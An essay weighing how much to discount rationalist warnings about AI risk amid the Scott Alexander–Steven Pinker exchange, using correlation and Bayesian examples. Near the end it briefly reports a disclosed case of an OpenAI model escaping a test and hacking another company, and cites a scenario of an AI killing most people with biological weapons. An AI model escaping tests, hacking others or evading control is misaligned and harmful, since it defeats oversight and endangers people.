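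On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, saying that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". In another post that day, Alexander listed what he regarded as personal attacks. He accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that members of Alexander's group fear AI only because they're male, that nobody can trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles", and that their beliefs are insensitive to people worried about AI's nearer harms. Alexander said other posts had called the group paranoid or said that people should laugh it out of the room.

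Pinker declined the debate six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argued that debates with an audience vote reward zingers, and that bets should be about predictions people can verify. He apologised for any inadvertent offence and wrote that he admired Alexander immensely and agreed with him about almost everything. "We're both rationalists," he added, using the word in its ordinary sense. He denied ever criticising Alexander publicly or calling him "paranoid" or a "weird moron". He still considered most doom scenarios preposterous, but said that attacking an idea shouldn't be confused with attacking a person.

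The principle is right, but the denial addresses a narrower charge than Alexander's. He had complained about attacks on "us", and saying that people fear AI because they are male is a comment about those people, even if it names nobody. However, Alexander's list mixes what Pinker wrote with what he only shared. People share posts for many reasons, so the list would be more damaging if Pinker had written every item.

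In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agrees that debates are bad for finding the truth. He had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable", and he liked the idea of reading it aloud to him on stage and asking "Really?" after each sentence. But he also answers Pinker's arguments, beginning with the claim that it's a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to humans to machines. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that's good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

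Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will pass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to expect it to stop just below the human level. He adds that different mental abilities tend to rise together in people, other animals and AI. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

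He also went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the AI critic Gary Marcus noticed that models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 got the sum right. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By the time Alexander wrote his letter, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

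Alexander has the stronger argument in this part of the exchange, since Pinker has repeatedly underestimated how capable AI would become. But a very capable AI won't necessarily try to kill anyone, and it might still need the slow experiments Pinker has in mind. Alexander's rationalist background is no reason to discount his answer, because nothing in it, including the outcome of the trophy problem, depends on who he is.

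In late November Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026). It opens with the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, which Alexander and his co-writers had called their single most likely year, was only about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030, so the arrival of 2027 can't refute that part of the story.

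### The case for a discount

Without the insults, the critics' case comes to something like this:

1. Many of the best-known people who warn about AI learned to fear it from the same books, websites and friends, so they aren't independent witnesses.
2. People who already feared AI chose to work on AI safety, so it is no surprise that people who work on AI safety are afraid.
3. Some of them would lose money or status if the fear went out of fashion.
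4. Their warnings should therefore count for much less than the same number of warnings from unconnected experts with nothing at stake.

All of this is at least partly true. The conclusion is also modest, since people who accept it would give the warnings less weight but wouldn't ignore them.

### Thirty people who count as two

Suppose thirty people each estimate how dangerous AI is, and each makes some error. If the errors are unrelated, many of them cancel when somebody takes the average. But if all thirty read the same essays at nineteen, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and an average can't fix that. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone makes the same mistake. If *n* people are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as good as the average of this many independent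 people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With an invented correlation *r* of 0.5, the thirty count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about two. Even three hundred such people would count as about two, because the count can never exceed 1/*r*. Two equally good experts with no connection to the group or to each other would add about as much information as all thirty.

Nobody has measured the correlation among rationalists, but it can't be negligible. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page record of a conversation from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, discussed AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, worked at the institute Yudkowsky helped to create, and Coxon, its most famous former employee, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. Anyone who treats Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon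 as independent witnesses is counting some of the same evidence more than once.

This argument applies only to shared mistakes, and people can also agree because they have all noticed the same fact. Thirty engineers who trained together may say that a bridge is cracked because it is cracked. Members of the community also don't simply repeat each other. Christiano published a long list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, and Aaronson knew the case for worrying about AI for years before events persuaded him. At a correlation of 0.1, thirty people would count as nearly eight independent people. Even at a correlation of 1, they would count as one, so shared origins can't reduce the weight of their warning to zero.

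Some of the other people warning about AI come from outside the rationalist community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Both began campaigning about AI's dangers in 2023. They may have met some of the arguments through people close to the rationalists, but they could test them against decades of their own research, and they had good reason to hope that their life's work wasn't dangerous. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, isn't worried about these dangers.

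Alexander also cites a 2024 study in which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Grace has long-standing ties to the rationalists, so a suspicious reader might check how she worded the questions. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to respond. Still, it seems unlikely that so many researchers are taking part in a smokescreen.

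### People who were already afraid

How strongly a warning counts as evidence depends on how much more likely the person would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. A visitor who finds that everyone at a seminary believes in God learns little about whether God exists. Critics can say much the same about a visitor who finds that everyone at an AI safety institute believes AI is dangerous.

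In a hypothetical example, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and a habitual worrier has a 90% chance of warning about it if it is dangerous and a 60% chance if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, AI is dangerous in 100, and the worrier warns in 90 of them. It is safe in the other 900, and the worrier warns in 540. Only 90 of the 630 warnings are correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 14%.

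Suppose a reluctant expert would warn with probability 0.5 if there were danger and 0.05 if there weren't. The expert warns in 50 of the dangerous worlds and 45 of the safe ones, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate of the chance of danger to about 53%. The table also includes a person who warns equally often in both cases, and shows what the estimate should be if each person stays silent.

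| Invented person | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there isn't | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual worrier | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Reluctant expert | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% | 6% |
| Warns regardless | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10% | 10% |

A habitual worrier is worth listening to mainly when they become less worried. If Yudkowsky announced that the danger had passed, people should take more notice than they do of his repeated warnings. Hinton and Bengio are closer to the reluctant expert. Coxon falls in between, because he had known the argument since school but spent three years making models more capable before he quit.

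The two calculations can be roughly combined. Each warning from a habitual worrier multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, so thirty independent warnings would raise a listener's estimate from 10% to near certainty. If the thirty people count as only two independent sources, the estimate rises to about 20%. The formula for averages doesn't strictly apply to yes-or-no warnings, but the gap is so large that most of it would remain under a more careful method. The critics are right that a long list of worried rationalists looks far more impressive than it should.

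The same kind of selection affects every other group of experts. People who expected AI to be wonderful also chose to work on it, and people who found talk of extinction silly had little reason to spend years studying the risk. Conference authors like those Grace surveyed are probably about as close as anyone can get to a group that didn't choose AI because of the danger.

### Money and status

Critics who suspect a financial motive offer several explanations. One is that companies call their products deadly to advertise how powerful they are. Another is that they talk about extinction to distract people from harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular, according to Alexander, is that companies want rules so strict that only a few large ones can meet them.

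Alexander's best reply is that the fear came before the money. In October 2013 Amodei didn't work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. The record of that conversation therefore weakens the charge of greed, though it supports the charge of shared origins. Alexander also quotes a *New Yorker* account of an OpenAI adviser, hired by Amodei in 2017, who presented executives with a plan to avoid an arms race between AI developers. Greg Brockman, the company's president, reportedly kept asking how they would raise more money, so he, at least, didn't see the warning as a way to get rich.

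Other people risked or gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which, Fortune (2026) pointed out, protects him from the charge that he stood to get rich from the company.

Companies can still use a sincere fear for commercial purposes. Anthropic's leaders can believe their own warnings and also notice that a reputation for caution attracts customers. Alexander also overstates Hinton's independence when he says that Hinton wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out.

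Status is harder to rule out as a motive than money. Someone who gives up shares may gain fame, invitations and the admiration of friends, and within the rationalist community a grim forecast can bring respect. But ignoring everyone with something to gain would leave hardly anyone to listen to, because the sceptics have interests too. Well-known sceptics also get invitations, LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and Johnston found investors and industry groups among the people telling the public to follow the money.

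### Checking the argument instead

Testimony matters most when people can't check a claim for themselves. Nobody needs to trust a mathematician's character to follow a proof, and parts of the case about AI can be checked in a similar way. Anyone can give a model a problem that its predecessor couldn't solve. OpenAI itself disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test and hacked another company, so a reader can accept this without relying on a rationalist's word. Such incidents show that developers sometimes lose control of their models, though getting from there to human extinction takes several more steps.

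The community's judgement counts for most in those later steps, so a discount is most reasonable there. No experiment can show what a machine far more intelligent than humans would do, and people's estimates of the risk vary enormously. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, Pinker reports that Alexander has estimated between one in five and one in three, and Kokotajlo says about 80%. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". The three forecasters aren't all estimating exactly the same thing, but the spread suggests that none of them has a reliable method.

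That is a little unfair, because a listener still learns more from a rough number than from "I'm worried." But somebody who hears "30%" from a rationalist shouldn't treat it like a 30% chance of rain, because nobody can check predictions of extinction against thousands of past outcomes, as forecasters can with rain.

Checking arguments also takes time and knowledge that many people don't have. Marshall can't study machine learning in depth before every column, but he can look for people from other backgrounds who share the worry, check which claims a company has admitted against its own interest, and give little weight to the tenth person from the same group house.

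### What remains after the discount

If the listener decides that rationalists would warn about AI just as often whether or not it was dangerous, a warning from one of them carries no information, as in the last row of the table. The listener's estimate of the chance of danger then stays at 10%. A warning could lower it only if rationalists were more likely to give one when AI was safe than when it was dangerous, which Duncan and Marshall don't suggest.

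If rationalists would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, their warning isn't evidence of danger, but ignoring it doesn't make AI any safer. To lower their estimate of the risk below 10%, the listener needs evidence about AI itself, such as a reliable way to find out what a model is trying to do before its release.

A listener's starting estimate of the danger therefore matters more than how much they trust rationalists. Someone who thought the danger was one in a million can ignore Coxon and keep that estimate, but would need a reason for such confidence when more than half of the researchers in Grace's survey put it at 10% or higher. Pinker rejects the talk of doom but still says the dangers of AI are real. Robbins noticed that he and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it.
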